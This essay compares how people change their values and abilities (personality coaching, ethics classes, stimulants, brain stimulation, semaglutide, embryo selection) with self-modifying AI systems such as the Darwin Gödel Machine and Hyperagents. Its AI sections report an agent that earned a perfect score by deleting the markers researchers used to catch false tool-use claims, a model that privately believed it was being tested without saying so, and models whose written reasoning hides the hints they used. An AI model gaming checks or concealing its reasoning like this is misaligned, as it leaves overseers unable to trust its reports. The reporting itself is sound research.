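The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some choices can't be made in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and picking the best. She asks readers to imagine they have a chance to become a vampire, and that all their friends who have done it say it is wonderful but can't be understood until you try it. Her main real-life example is having a first child. Before the birth, parents can't know what it will be like to love that particular child, and the experience may change what they care about.

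Suppose a woman now rates life with a child at 3 out of 10 and life without one at 7. If she became a mother, she would rate them 9 and 2. She should stay childless according to her present values, but have the child according to the values she would acquire. Averaging the ratings would not help, because the difficulty is deciding whose ratings to count. Paul suggests that she can instead choose by asking whether she wants to find out what the new life is like and who she would become.

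Agnes Callard argues in *Aspiration* (2018) that people mostly acquire values gradually, by working at it. Consider a man who finds classical music dull but takes a class because he suspects he is missing something. He can't yet have a music lover's reason for listening. If he only wanted to impress clients, Callard would call him ambitious, because he would be pursuing something he already valued. If he is instead trying to learn to love music, she calls him an aspirant and his reason "proleptic". He has a dim sense that music is worth loving, knows that his understanding is poor, and listens to improve it. The standard that guides him is the one he is trying to acquire, and if he succeeds, he will later understand what he was doing better than he does now.

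Paul and Callard therefore disagree about which standard applies. Paul holds that present values can't settle the choice, so the person has to decide whether she wants the discovery itself. Callard thinks a value can guide a person before he has fully acquired it. Her account fits more of ordinary life, since even parents usually grow into the role over years, but it works best when the value is a good one. A cult recruit may also feel that he sees something dimly and must study harder, and he will also approve later, just as Paul's vampires all recommend being a vampire. Later approval shows that a person's standard has changed, but it can't show by itself that the change was an improvement.

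Koch treats transformative experience as a borderline case of revising a criterion. The revision counts as reflective only if the person foresees that her preferences will change and goes ahead partly because of this. A couple who want a baby, have one, and are astonished by how much they change have not revised their values reflectively.

### Means that turn into ends

The problem of revising values hardly arises in standard decision theory. As *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder* explains, a textbook agent has a utility function, which measures how much it likes each outcome, and uses its beliefs to work out which action will probably bring about the outcomes it likes. New information can change the agent's beliefs, and therefore its actions, but not its utility function. If it learns that the shop has run out of orange juice, it stops expecting to get juice there, but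 it likes juice as much as before.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people don't keep means and ends separate. The brain seems to merge different kinds of value into a single sense of value, so means can turn into ends, as when someone comes to love the drive to the shops. People also take lasting new principles from novels and films. Even in theory, it can be hard to tell whether someone has learned what satisfies their values or what those values are. If you try a new brand of juice and hate it, you could say that you only ever wanted a delicious flavour and have learned that this juice doesn't provide it, or that you were unsure how much you liked juice and now know. The case of people who turn against slavery is ambiguous in the same way.

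If people judge possible new values by the ones they already have, the values they end up with depend a good deal on the ones they started with and on luck. Yudkowsky and Soares know several people who trace their outlook to a single thought they had one day when they were about six, and who doubt they would have had it later. Such memories are not very reliable, but the general point is plausible. The forum post *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* argues, more hopefully, that people could steer the drift of their values, because they can observe their own minds, but that they rarely try. The post has no data on this, and the choice-blindness experiments suggest that people can miss a change in their own preferences even while explaining it.

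### People who set out to change their personality

Psychologists have better evidence about personality traits, the lasting tendencies in how someone feels, thinks and behaves. Most research uses five: extraversion, emotional stability, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness to experience. Gander and Wagner (2023), in *Which positive personality traits do people want to change?*, report that most people want to change some of their traits, typically ones they and others think they lack. In Frankfurt's terms, a shy man who wishes he enjoyed parties has a second-order desire.

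In 2015 Nathan Hudson and Chris Fraley published two experiments in which students rated their own traits and behaviour over 16 weeks. Those who said at the start that they wanted more of a trait tended to report more of it by the end. In one experiment, some students also set goals and listed steps towards them, but this didn't help. In the other, some learned to write specific if-then plans, such as "If I see a classmate in the café, I will ask to join her", and these students changed more. In a later study, Hudson and colleagues gave students weekly challenges, and how much the students changed depended on how many they completed.

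The largest trial is by Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues (2021), in *Changing personality traits with the help of a digital personality change intervention*. It involved 1,523 people and a smartphone app that coached them for three months, partly through a conversational agent. Each person chose a trait to raise or lower. The researchers also asked friends, relatives and partners what they had noticed. The table gives the changes in standard deviations:

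| Goal | Participants' own ratings | Other people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| To increase a trait | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| To decrease a trait | −0.58 | −0.22 (not significant) |

A rise of 0.52 would take an average person to about the 70th percentile, and one of 0.35 to about the 64th. The changes were still there three months after the coaching stopped. The friends' ratings are the most valuable evidence, because people who have spent three months trying to become more outgoing have a motive to say they succeeded, though the friends may also have known about the attempt. The comparison group waited only one month before getting the app, so the trial can't show what would have happened over the whole period without coaching.

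Küchler, Borgdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Personality intervention affects emotional stability and extraversion similarly in older and younger adults*, tried another way to avoid relying only on self-report. They gave 165 people aged 19 to 78 an eight-week course in handling stress and dealing with others. Participants filled in questionnaires and took a computer test of how quickly they associated themselves with words for a trait, which is harder to fake. The questionnaires showed increases in emotional stability and extraversion, but the computer test showed a change only in extraversion. Older people changed as much as younger ones, perhaps because they put in more effort. This analysis didn't compare taking the course with being on the waiting list, so some of the change could have come from taking the same tests repeatedly.

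In 2024 Peter Haehner and colleagues reviewed the research on deliberate personality change. They concluded that wanting to change is usually not enough, and that structured programmes can help. This fits the evidence on if-then plans. They also noted that most studies relied on young adults and self-reports. *Does realizing strengths, insight, and behavioral practice through a psychological intervention promote personality change?* offers a clue to how the programmes work. When participants reported more insight and practice than usual in one week, they tended to be more extraverted and emotionally stable in the next.

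People's traits can also change when they are trying to do something else. *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention* describes a meta-analysis of 207 clinical studies in which patients seeking help for depression or anxiety became markedly less neurotic over an average of 24 weeks, with most of the change in the first few. Part of this change may be recovery from the illness, since people score as more neurotic while they are depressed.

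These changes are sizeable, and in the trials where participants chose their goals, they are clearly reflective. They are also broader than a habit such as flossing, because they affect behaviour in many situations. But a shy man who becomes more outgoing usually does so because he already valued friendship or success at work. He has changed his character to suit his values, which may have stayed the same.

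### What an ethics class changes

Moral argument is a more direct way to try to change what people value. Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) tested it on 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes. Half read an article on the ethics of eating meat, could watch a video, and discussed the subject for 50 minutes. The other half did the same with charitable giving. The researchers then obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students, so they didn't have to rely on what students said they ate.

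Before the class, 52 per cent of purchases of at least $4.99 in both groups contained meat. Afterwards the figure was 45 per cent for students who had studied meat and still 52 per cent for those who had studied charity. In a questionnaire, 43 per cent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the charity group. A second study by the same team, with three more classes, found a similar fall in meat purchases, from 51 to 42 per cent.

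About an hour of philosophy therefore changed what some people did, which is more than many philosophers had expected. It is less clear whether it changed their values. The students in the second study read an article by James Rachels, which argues from the premise that it is wrong to cause pain without a good reason and then describes how farms treat animals. A student could be persuaded by this without giving up any standard she already held. Most of the students had also enrolled in a course without setting out to change.

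Reflecting on ethics for a living does not seem to make people behave much better. Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust (2014) surveyed ethicists, other philosophers and professors in other subjects, and checked some of the answers against records of their behaviour. On most measures, such as voting, answering students' emails and staying in touch with their mothers, ethicists behaved much like the other professors. About 60 per cent of ethicists thought it wrong to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 19 per cent of professors outside philosophy, but 37 per cent of ethicists had eaten some at their last evening meal, compared with 45 per cent of professors outside philosophy.

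Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner (2019) repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. They got the same overall result, except that ethicists there reported eating less meat. Neither survey was an experiment, so they can't rule out that ethicists would have behaved worse if they had never studied ethics. But the results make it hard to believe that years of reflection reliably bring people's behavior into line with their principles.

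### Learned values and innate drives

In *Foom & Doom 2*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes offers an explanation of why some wants give way to reflection and others don't. He distinguishes innate drives from the desires that people build on them. Evolution supplied the drives, such as hunger, aversion to pain, and an interest in other people's approval. Together they act as a reward function, a built-in rule that scores what happens to a person. He locates this function mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, old structures deep in the brain. Over a lifetime, the rewards shape a second, learned system that evaluates plans before the person carries them out.

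Suppose a girl has never tried skateboarding, and her learned system rates the idea as dull. Then someone she admires takes it up, and the idea starts to appeal because she has an innate wish to be like people she admires. If someone she despised had taken it up, that might have put her off. In the conditioning equation, learning changes V, the value she expects, while innate circuits largely determine λ, the reward that V moves towards. Elsewhere, Byrnes treats those circuits as mostly determined by genes, with little room for learning to change them.

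The learned system can sometimes prevent the innate one from changing it. Byrnes gives the example of people who refuse to try an addictive drug because they expect its reward to change what they want, and they don't want to become addicted. This is a reflective choice about one's future values, the reverse of the leap Paul describes.

Biologists have evidence against a strict division between the two systems. In 2020 Stefanos Stagkourakis and colleagues let male mice win a series of fights. The winners became more aggressive, and synapses in a part of the hypothalamus that controls attack grew stronger. When the researchers weakened those synapses with light, winning had less effect. So learning can alter at least one innate circuit in mice, though in this study it changed how strongly they attacked and didn't give them a new drive.

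The model is also hard to refute where human values are concerned. A hunger striker overrides one of the strongest drives. Byrnes could say that pride, or solidarity with her comrades, rewards her more than food would, but he could explain almost any value in a similar way. And even if every value comes from an innate drive, the drive doesn't determine what the value is. The same wish for approval can help to produce a monk in one place and a banker in another. Byrnes points out that someone can sincerely want to be a good friend and put all her intelligence into it.

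How deeply people can change their values therefore depends on which of the two systems contains the evaluation criterion. People revise criteria in the learned system all the time, sometimes on purpose, but they can hardly change the innate reward function by thinking. A person with depression may want very much to enjoy what she used to enjoy and not know how to start. A man on a diet can come to value being thin, plan his meals and avoid the bakery, but he will still get hungry unless he takes a drug that alters appetite.

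## Altering the brain with drugs, stimulation and genetics

A dieter who takes a drug to reduce his hunger is acting on his brain directly, without learning anything. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that nobody had rewritten the brain. Surgeons were already implanting electrodes in people with Parkinson's disease by the 1990s, so he can't have meant that nobody had interfered with it. A drug or an electrode counts against his claim only if it improves how the brain works.

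### Stimulants

Doctors prescribe methylphenidate (Ritalin) and dextroamphetamine for ADHD, and modafinil for narcolepsy, which makes people fall asleep during the day. Some healthy students and employees take these drugs to think better. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) pooled 47 studies of single doses in healthy people who weren't short of sleep. The table gives the benefits over placebo in standard deviations.

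| Drug | Average benefit | Abilities that clearly improved |
|---|---|---|
| Modafinil | 0.12 | Updating working memory (0.28) |
| Methylphenidate | 0.21 | Recall (0.43), sustained attention (0.42), holding back a response (0.27) |
| Dextroamphetamine | 0.21 (not significant) | None |

A benefit of 0.21 would take an average person to about the 58th percentile. Roberts and colleagues conclude that dextroamphetamine doesn't improve thinking, but its average benefit was the same as methylphenidate's, and results varied too much between studies to rule out either no effect or a moderate one. All three averages may be too high, because 22 papers lacked usable figures and many had found no benefit. *Enhancement stimulants* describes a double-blind study of Adderall, a mixture of amphetamine salts, that found no effect on any of its many measures of memory, creativity and mental control.

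Most real work is more complicated than these tests. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) asked 40 people to fill a knapsack with the most valuable set of items it could carry. Suppose the limit is 10 kilograms. One item weighs 6 kilograms and is worth £9, and two others each weigh 5 kilograms and are worth £7. If you start with the item worth most per kilogram, you get £9 and have no room for anything else, but the other two are worth £14 together. With more items, finding the best set takes a systematic search.

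Each participant did the task on four days, after taking methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil or a placebo. They found the best answer about half the time, with or without a drug, but on the drugs their knapsacks were worth slightly less on average. They also worked harder on the drugs; on methylphenidate, they spent about 29 seconds longer on each problem, an increase that Good Morning America put at around 50 per cent, and made six more moves. Each move gained them less, and the first full knapsack they tried had less in common with the best one, so they seem to have searched less systematically.

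People who gained the most from each move on placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, while the weaker performers rose above it. Chance alone would pull the best performers back towards the average, but not below it. Even so, the study had only 40 participants and needs repeating with more.

A single dose wears off within a day or so, so taking one hardly counts as self-modification unless the person learns something lasting while the drug is active. Roberts and colleagues note that people believe these drugs are effective enhancers, which the evidence doesn't support. If Bowman and colleagues are right, a student who feels sharper on methylphenidate may only be trying harder.

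### Electrical stimulation

In transcranial direct current stimulation, electrodes on the scalp pass a weak current through the head, which makes the neurons underneath slightly more or less likely to fire. Anyone can buy a device or build one at home. The current is hard to aim. When Mihály Vöröslakos and colleagues (2018) measured it in human cadavers, the scalp and skull kept about three-quarters of it from reaching the brain.

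In 2015 Jared Horvath and colleagues pooled studies of single sessions of electrical brain stimulation in healthy adults and found no reliable effect on thinking, though other researchers objected to how they combined the results. Repeated sessions may do more. Shrey Grover and colleagues (2022) gave older adults 20 minutes of alternating current a day for four consecutive days, and their memory for lists of words was still better a month later.

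Stimulation may also improve one ability while impairing another. *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* describes an experiment by Teresa Iuculano and Roi Cohen Kadosh (2013) on learning about numbers. Stimulating one brain area helped people learn but made their use of what they had learned less automatic, while stimulating another area did the reverse. The experiment was small, and it doesn't show that every improvement impairs another ability. But someone using a stimulation headset at home might notice that she was learning faster and never think to check whether another ability had got worse.

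Deep brain stimulation is much more direct. A surgeon places thin electrodes inside the brain, and a battery under the skin powers them for years. Günther Deuschl and colleagues (2006) tested it in 156 people with advanced Parkinson's disease. After six months, movement symptoms off medication had eased by about 41 per cent in those with electrodes and had hardly changed in those treated only with drugs. Depression has been harder to treat. Paul Holtzheimer and colleagues (2017) implanted electrodes in 90 people with depression and switched them on in 60. Six months later, 20 per cent of those 60 had responded, compared with 17 per cent of the other 30.

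Stimulation can also unintentionally change what people want. Mariska Mantione and colleagues (2014) describe a man treated for obsessive-compulsive disorder who had never cared much about music. With the stimulator on, he developed a passion for Johnny Cash, and when the battery ran down he went back to his old tastes.

Albert Leentjens and colleagues (2004) describe a Dutch man whose stimulator relieved his Parkinson's disease but made him manic. With it off, he could think clearly but was bedridden, and with it on, he could move but wasn't competent to make decisions. His doctors switched it off to ask him which he preferred, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital. This was a reflective choice, because he understood what each setting did to him. But neither he nor his doctors could restore his movement without causing mania, so their control over the stimulator's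 effects was much less precise than the placement of the electrodes might suggest.

### Drugs that weaken a craving

Many people who drink too much have a second-order desire to want alcohol less. Semaglutide, the drug in Wegovy and Ozempic, may help some of them. It imitates GLP-1, a hormone that the gut releases after meals and that affects brain circuits for appetite and reward. Some patients who took such drugs for obesity or diabetes found they had lost interest in drinking.

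Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025), in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, gave 48 adults low doses of semaglutide or a placebo for nine weeks. Those on semaglutide reported less craving and drank less on drinking days, but they drank on about as many days as the placebo group. The researchers had excluded anyone who was trying to cut down, so the results are evidence that the drug can work without any effort to resist. It also means that the participants had not chosen to weaken their craving.

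*Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder* (Klausen, Justesen and colleagues, 2026) provides a better example of that choice. The researchers gave either semaglutide or a placebo to 108 people with obesity who had sought help for their drinking, and offered all of them therapy. At the start, participants drank heavily on about 17 days out of 30. After 26 weeks, this had fallen by about 12 days with semaglutide and 8 with the placebo. Craving, on a scale from 0 to 30, fell by 9.2 and 6.1 points respectively.

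A blood marker of drinking also fell with semaglutide, but on average it did not change in the placebo group, even though that group reported drinking much less. Some of its members may have exaggerated their progress or cut down before the first blood test, since the researchers measured changes in reported drinking from the heaviest 30 of the previous 40 days. More than half the semaglutide group felt nauseous, compared with 7 per cent of the placebo group, so many participants could probably guess which injection they were getting.

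Researchers don't know exactly how semaglutide reduces drinking. In the conditioning equation, it might lower λ, the reward that alcohol provides. V, the reward the drinker expects, would then fall a little with each drink. If she stopped taking the drug and kept drinking, λ would recover and V would rise again. The drug might also work partly by making people feel full.

Singh and Das (2026), in *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking*, point out that no trial has shown that the benefit lasts after treatment stops. The results also depend on what researchers measure. Kelley (2026) reports that semaglutide tablets reduced craving and heavy drinking in a Colorado trial. But Singh and Das say the tablets did not significantly reduce the trial's main measure, which was craving in response to alcohol cues in the laboratory.

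If semaglutide does lower λ, it makes a deeper change than changing a habit would, because it alters the innate reward function, which in Byrnes's account people can hardly change by thinking. The drug is also imprecise, since the people who took it in Klausen's trial also lost an average of 11 kilograms. A person can still use it reflectively without knowing how it works, because she knows which desire she wants to weaken and takes the drug for that reason.

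### Psychedelics and social learning

Some drugs may restore a kind of learning that fades with age. In *Psychedelics reopen the social reward learning critical period*, Nardou, Sawyer and colleagues (2023) kept mice with their cage-mates on one kind of bedding for a day, then alone on another for a day. Young mice come to prefer the bedding they associate with company, but adults mostly don't. After a single dose of psilocybin, LSD, ketamine or ibogaine, adult males learned the preference again. The group had earlier found the same effect with MDMA, but not with cocaine.

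The effect lasted less than a week with ketamine, two weeks with psilocybin or MDMA, three with LSD and at least four with ibogaine. In a brain area involved in reward, the drugs restored the ability of oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonds, to weaken incoming signals, without changing the ordinary strength of the synapses tested. This is metaplasticity, a change in the rules that govern how synapses change. The drugs also altered the activity of genes that affect the material around cells, some of which limits plasticity in other parts of the brain.

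What an animal learns during this period still depends on its experience. *The Psychedelic Future of Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Treatment* notes that MDMA reopened the period when mice took it with other mice, but not when they took it alone.

Nardou and colleagues speculate that psychedelics could be a "master key" to other critical periods, but nobody has shown that they reopen one in people. *Bedside to bench* hypothesizes that reopening a critical period explains why some adults with autism and social anxiety became more sociable after therapy with MDMA. The evidence that psychedelics can relieve depression is better. Guy Goodwin and colleagues (2022) found that a 25-milligram dose of psilocybin reduced symptoms more over three weeks than a 1-milligram dose, though patients can usually tell which dose they received, so their expectations may have contributed.

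Some evidence also supports Pope's guess that drugs can change something like the brain's learning rate. Jonathan Kanen and colleagues (2022) gave 19 healthy volunteers LSD or a placebo before a task in which they learned from rewards and punishments. Learning rates, estimated by fitting a model to their choices, were higher on LSD. The volunteers did the task while the drug was active, so the result doesn't show a lasting change.

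Someone who takes psilocybin hoping to become more open to others can choose her company, but not which synapses become easier to change, and she can't tell when they have returned to normal.

### Choosing between embryos

Genetic methods could alter how a brain develops in the first place. Couples having IVF often produce several embryos. A company can read each embryo's DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of a very large number of genetic variants. The parents can then implant the embryo with the highest score for intelligence. The expected gain in IQ points is roughly

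gain = 15 × r × √½ × Eₙ

where 15 is the standard deviation of IQ and r is the correlation between the score and IQ. The √½ is there because embryos from the same parents vary less than unrelated people do. Eₙ is how far the best of n embryos will typically be above their average, in standard deviations. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten.

| Share of IQ differences the score predicts | 2 embryos | 5 embryos | 10 embryos |
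|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (r = 0.22) | 1.3 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| 16% (r = 0.40) | 2.4 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| 50% (r = 0.71) | 4.2 | 8.7 | 11.5 |

Each extra embryo adds less than the one before, and going from five to ten raises the gain by only about a third. In 2019, Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated a gain of about 2.5 points with the scores then available, close to the top row's figure for five embryos. The bottom row matches a best case that Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom calculated in 2014.

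Companies now claim gains similar to those in the middle row. In 2024 The Guardian reported that Heliospect was telling customers that choosing from ten embryos would add more than six IQ points. In 2025 the company, renamed Herasight, reported that its score had a correlation of about 0.4 with cognitive ability, after correcting for the unreliability of the tests, and that it also predicted differences between siblings. Its researchers publicly questioned the accuracy of scores sold by a rival, Nucleus Genomics.

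The comparison between siblings matters because a score can predict differences between families partly by picking up differences in upbringing, which don't help in choosing between embryos. Scores are also less accurate for people whose ancestry differs from that of the original studies' mostly European participants. Even the chosen embryo may not implant. In 2024, the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics advised clinics not to offer polygenic screening of embryos yet.

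Even if a company's figures are right, parents can't be confident about an individual child. With five embryos and a correlation of 0.4, a child from a randomly picked embryo would outscore the child from the chosen embryo more than a third of the time.

Embryo selection changes a child, not the parents' brains, so the parents are not modifying themselves, and the child has no say. One could call it self-modification by a family or a species, but it is an imprecise form, because parents can choose only among the combinations of genes they have produced.

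### Editing genes

Gene editing could go beyond those combinations. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. He had targeted a single gene, but intelligence depends on thousands of variants with tiny effects. For most of them, researchers can't yet tell whether the variant itself matters or just tends to be inherited with one that does.

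Doctors can add a gene to a living brain. Some children are born unable to make an enzyme that the brain needs to produce dopamine. Surgeons can inject a virus carrying a working copy of the gene for that enzyme into the brain, a treatment that European regulators approved in 2022. The change is direct and well understood, but it repairs one known fault, and no comparable treatment exists to help healthy adults think better.

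In 2008 a reader asked Yudkowsky whether people who changed the genes that build their brains would be doing the same thing as a self-rewriting AI, only more slowly. He expected "relatively slow returns", because people know little about how genes affect brains and the brain is a messy starting point. Each round would also take 18 years while the children grew up. He thought a generation with an average IQ of 140 would be an enormous change for society, but not an intelligence explosion. If everyone used embryo selection and each generation gained five points, getting from 100 to 140 would take eight generations, or at least 144 years.

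Biologists might eventually shorten the 18-year wait between rounds of selection by growing eggs and sperm from an embryo's own cells instead of waiting for it to grow up. They have produced working eggs from stem cells in mice, but not yet in humans. Yudkowsky's other objection would still apply, because they would be selecting variants without knowing what most of them do in the brain.

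## How self-modifying machines compare

A program, unlike a brain, can in principle read and rewrite its own instructions, because programmers write them out in full. This is largely why people put self-modifying machines at the top of the scale. The machines researchers have built change much less of themselves than the theory allows.

### Programs that act on their own interpreter

An ordinary program has no access to the interpreter that runs it. If it uses the variable "price" and nobody has defined it, the interpreter stops with an error. In Brian Cantwell Smith's 3-LISP, the interpreter is itself a 3-LISP program, and special procedures can run at the interpreter's level. Such a procedure receives the expression the interpreter is working on, its table of variables, and a description of what it was going to do next. The procedure can add a value for "price" to the table, or change the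 next step, and then let the program continue.

Since the interpreter is also a program, another interpreter has to run it, and so on without end. Smith and Jim des Rivières found that a computer can wait to create a higher level until a program uses it, because all the unused levels would behave in the same standard way.

3-LISP ranks very high on reflectivity because its description of the interpreter is accurate and changing the description changes what the program does. But the language has no goal, so it provides no way to tell which changes are improvements.

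### Rewriting only after a proof

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a machine that does have a goal. He named it the Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel, who had shown how mathematical statements can refer to themselves. It would work like this:

1. The machine starts with a program for its ordinary work, a utility function that scores outcomes, and axioms that describe its hardware, its own code and its environment.
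2. Part of the program works through possible proofs, looking for one which shows that a particular rewrite satisfies

   E[U | rewrite now] > E[U | keep searching]

   where E[U] is the total utility that the machine can expect.
3. If it finds such a proof, it carries out the rewrite, which can replace any of its code, including the part that searches for proofs.

Suppose the machine earns 10 points an hour and has 100 hours left. A rewrite would raise this to 12 points but take an hour to install, during which the machine would earn nothing. It would end up with 1,188 points instead of 1,000. But the machine also has to prove that rewriting now is better than waiting, because further searching might turn up a better rewrite. Schmidhuber concluded that any rewrite it made would be the best choice available, given its axioms and utility function.

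The machine could even rewrite its utility function, but only if the change scored better under the old one, so it is still subject to what Koch calls the evaluative lock. It would also miss many good changes. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) prove in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that no general procedure can decide whether a change is an improvement. Proofs are especially hard to find for modern AI. For example, whether an extra tool helps a language model depends on the model's training and its task, and nobody can capture these factors in axioms.

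### Testing instead of proving

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system breeds coding agents. Each agent consists of a language model and some ordinary code around it, which gives the model instructions and tools. The first agent could only run commands and edit files. In each round:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
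2. The parent reviews records of its attempts at programming tasks and proposes one improvement.
3. It writes this improvement into its own code to create a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent and adds it to the archive, unless it can no longer edit code.

After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real Python projects. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had made the sort of changes a programmer might make. One change let the model view a few lines of a file instead of all of it, and another had it try several solutions and choose the best.

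Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the agents were getting better at improving agents. They ran a version in which the first agent made all the changes. That version's gains soon tapered off, so the later agents seem to have become better improvers, as recursive self-improvement requires.

The model's weights stayed the same throughout. In Yudkowsky's terms, the model was a protected level, because it did most of the thinking and nothing in the system could improve it. The agents were like a person who adopts better tools and working habits but keeps the same brain. Such changes can still make a large difference. When the researchers swapped in a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks in the first agent and 59.5 per cent in the best evolved agent.

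The agents also couldn't change the tests, but one got around a test in a side experiment, where the researchers tried to stop agents from claiming to have used tools they hadn't. It got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect false claims.

### Improving the improver

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that turned failures into proposals, and the agents couldn't edit it. *Hyperagents* describes a later version, by some of the same researchers, in which the agents can edit that procedure. The agent's starting instruction is simply to modify any part of its code.

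| System | What it can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine (never built in practical form) | Any of its code, after a proof | Its hardware |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | The model, the tests, how the system picks parents, how agents arrive at proposals |
| Hyperagents | The agent's code, including how it arrives at proposals | The model, the tests, how the system picks parents (in the main experiments) |

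Hyperagents raised their score on Polyglot from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent, about as large a gain as the earlier system's. They also improved at tasks other than programming. In one, the agent read research papers and predicted whether a conference had accepted them. The first agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so some of the improvement came from learning to do so. The best later agents typically scored 71 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for a system that people had designed.

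The most interesting experiment is close to Koch's transfer test. The researchers took agents that had evolved on paper review and robotics, and used them to create agents for a new task, grading solutions to difficult mathematics problems. They kept the improving part of each agent fixed and compared different starting points after 50 rounds:

| What the researchers transferred | Typical gain in grading accuracy (percentage points) |
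|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| The part that does tasks | 10 |
| The part that makes improvements | 62 |
| Both | 63 |

The agents had therefore learned something general about how to improve, much as Harlow's monkeys learned how to approach any new pair of objects. For example, they had started recording which changes worked and writing notes for later rounds. In one case of reflective modification of a control rule, an agent noted that an attempt to make the paper reviewer less harsh had gone too far, and it now accepted 94 per cent of papers.

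Transferred experience mostly gave the agents a head start. After 200 rounds in which agents could keep changing the part of themselves that makes improvements, those with transferred experience reached 64 per cent and those without it reached 61, a difference that could easily be chance.

Other researchers have built systems that change a model's weights. In 2025 Adam Zweiger and colleagues had a language model read passages, write its own study notes, and train on those notes. It then correctly answered 47 per cent of questions about the passages from memory, compared with 33.5 per cent when it trained on the passages alone. The model had also practised writing notes that helped it learn. Like Pope's readers, it chose its training data, but the procedure that adjusted its weights stayed the same. It tended to forget earlier passages as it learned new ones.

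### Weights that anyone can copy and few can read

Engineers can copy a model's weights exactly and change any of them, but knowing which ones to change is much harder. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains that researchers can see every artificial neuron and connection, but found no neuron that simply stood for cats. Instead, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Maps of these combinations looked promising in small models but proved unreliable in large ones.

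*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the interpretability team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has changed its priorities. The team used to aim mainly for a full account of how networks work, but now prioritizes research likely to help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so researchers can learn less from what they write.

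*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the newer tools, which translates a model's internal activity into text. The researchers trained one copy of a model to describe a pattern of activity in words and another to rebuild the pattern from the description. The more closely the rebuilt pattern matches the original, the more information the description must contain. Using this tool, they found cases where Claude Opus 4.6 believed that someone was testing it but didn't say so.

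Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons in large models are now understandable, and that they seemed jumbled before partly because early networks had flaws and researchers' tools were weak. In a preliminary check of one language model, he estimated that about 90 per cent of neurons had one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. *I Can See Everything* calls this important work but warns that it doesn't mean researchers will soon solve interpretability. Being able to label a neuron is also far from knowing how to improve a network, just as a surgeon who knows that a patch of cortex responds to faces doesn't therefore know how to make someone better at recognising them.

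### What models can report about themselves

Even if researchers could completely explain a model's weights, the model itself would not have that explanation. To find out what information a model has about itself, researchers have to test it, much as psychologists test people.

In 2025 Jack Lindsey recorded a Claude model's internal activity for a concept, such as shouting, and added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation. He then asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials, and it almost never reported an unusual thought when he had added nothing. It often named the concept before writing anything related to it, so in those cases it couldn't have been guessing from its own words.

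Another of his experiments resembles choice blindness. He inserted an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually replied that the word was an accident. If he had first added activity representing the word inside the model, it more often replied that it had meant to write the word and made up a reason for it.

Felix Binder and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could predict its own behaviour better than another model could. They asked, for example, whether the second letter of the first model's answer would be a vowel. After training, Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time. GPT-4o, a more capable model trained on Llama's answers, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. Llama therefore seems to have used some information about itself that GPT-4o lacked, but this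 method didn't work on more complicated tasks.

Models can also be wrong about how they reach an answer. Researchers at Anthropic traced how one Claude model added 36 and 59. Some pathways estimated the total while others worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in school, carrying the one. Like the shoppers who explained their choice of stockings, it gave a standard explanation that didn't match the actual process.

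In another 2025 study, researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with hints to the answers. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned this only about 25 per cent of the time. For DeepSeek R1, the figure was about 39 per cent.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang conclude that current models show only "quasi-introspection", because nobody has shown that a model has the complete access to its own workings that their theory requires. People wouldn't meet that standard either. The experiments suggest that models have some real self-knowledge, though it is narrow and unreliable. Developers have since released much more capable models, so these success rates may be out of date.

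### Whether code is easier to edit than a brain

An advanced AI may not find it much easier to improve itself than people do, even though editing code is easier than brain surgery. Code may seem easy to edit mainly because today's programs are far simpler than brains. Programmers have also spent decades inventing languages that let them work with readable commands instead of individual bits. An AI as complicated as a brain might have just as much trouble understanding itself, even if every part of it is stored on a disk.

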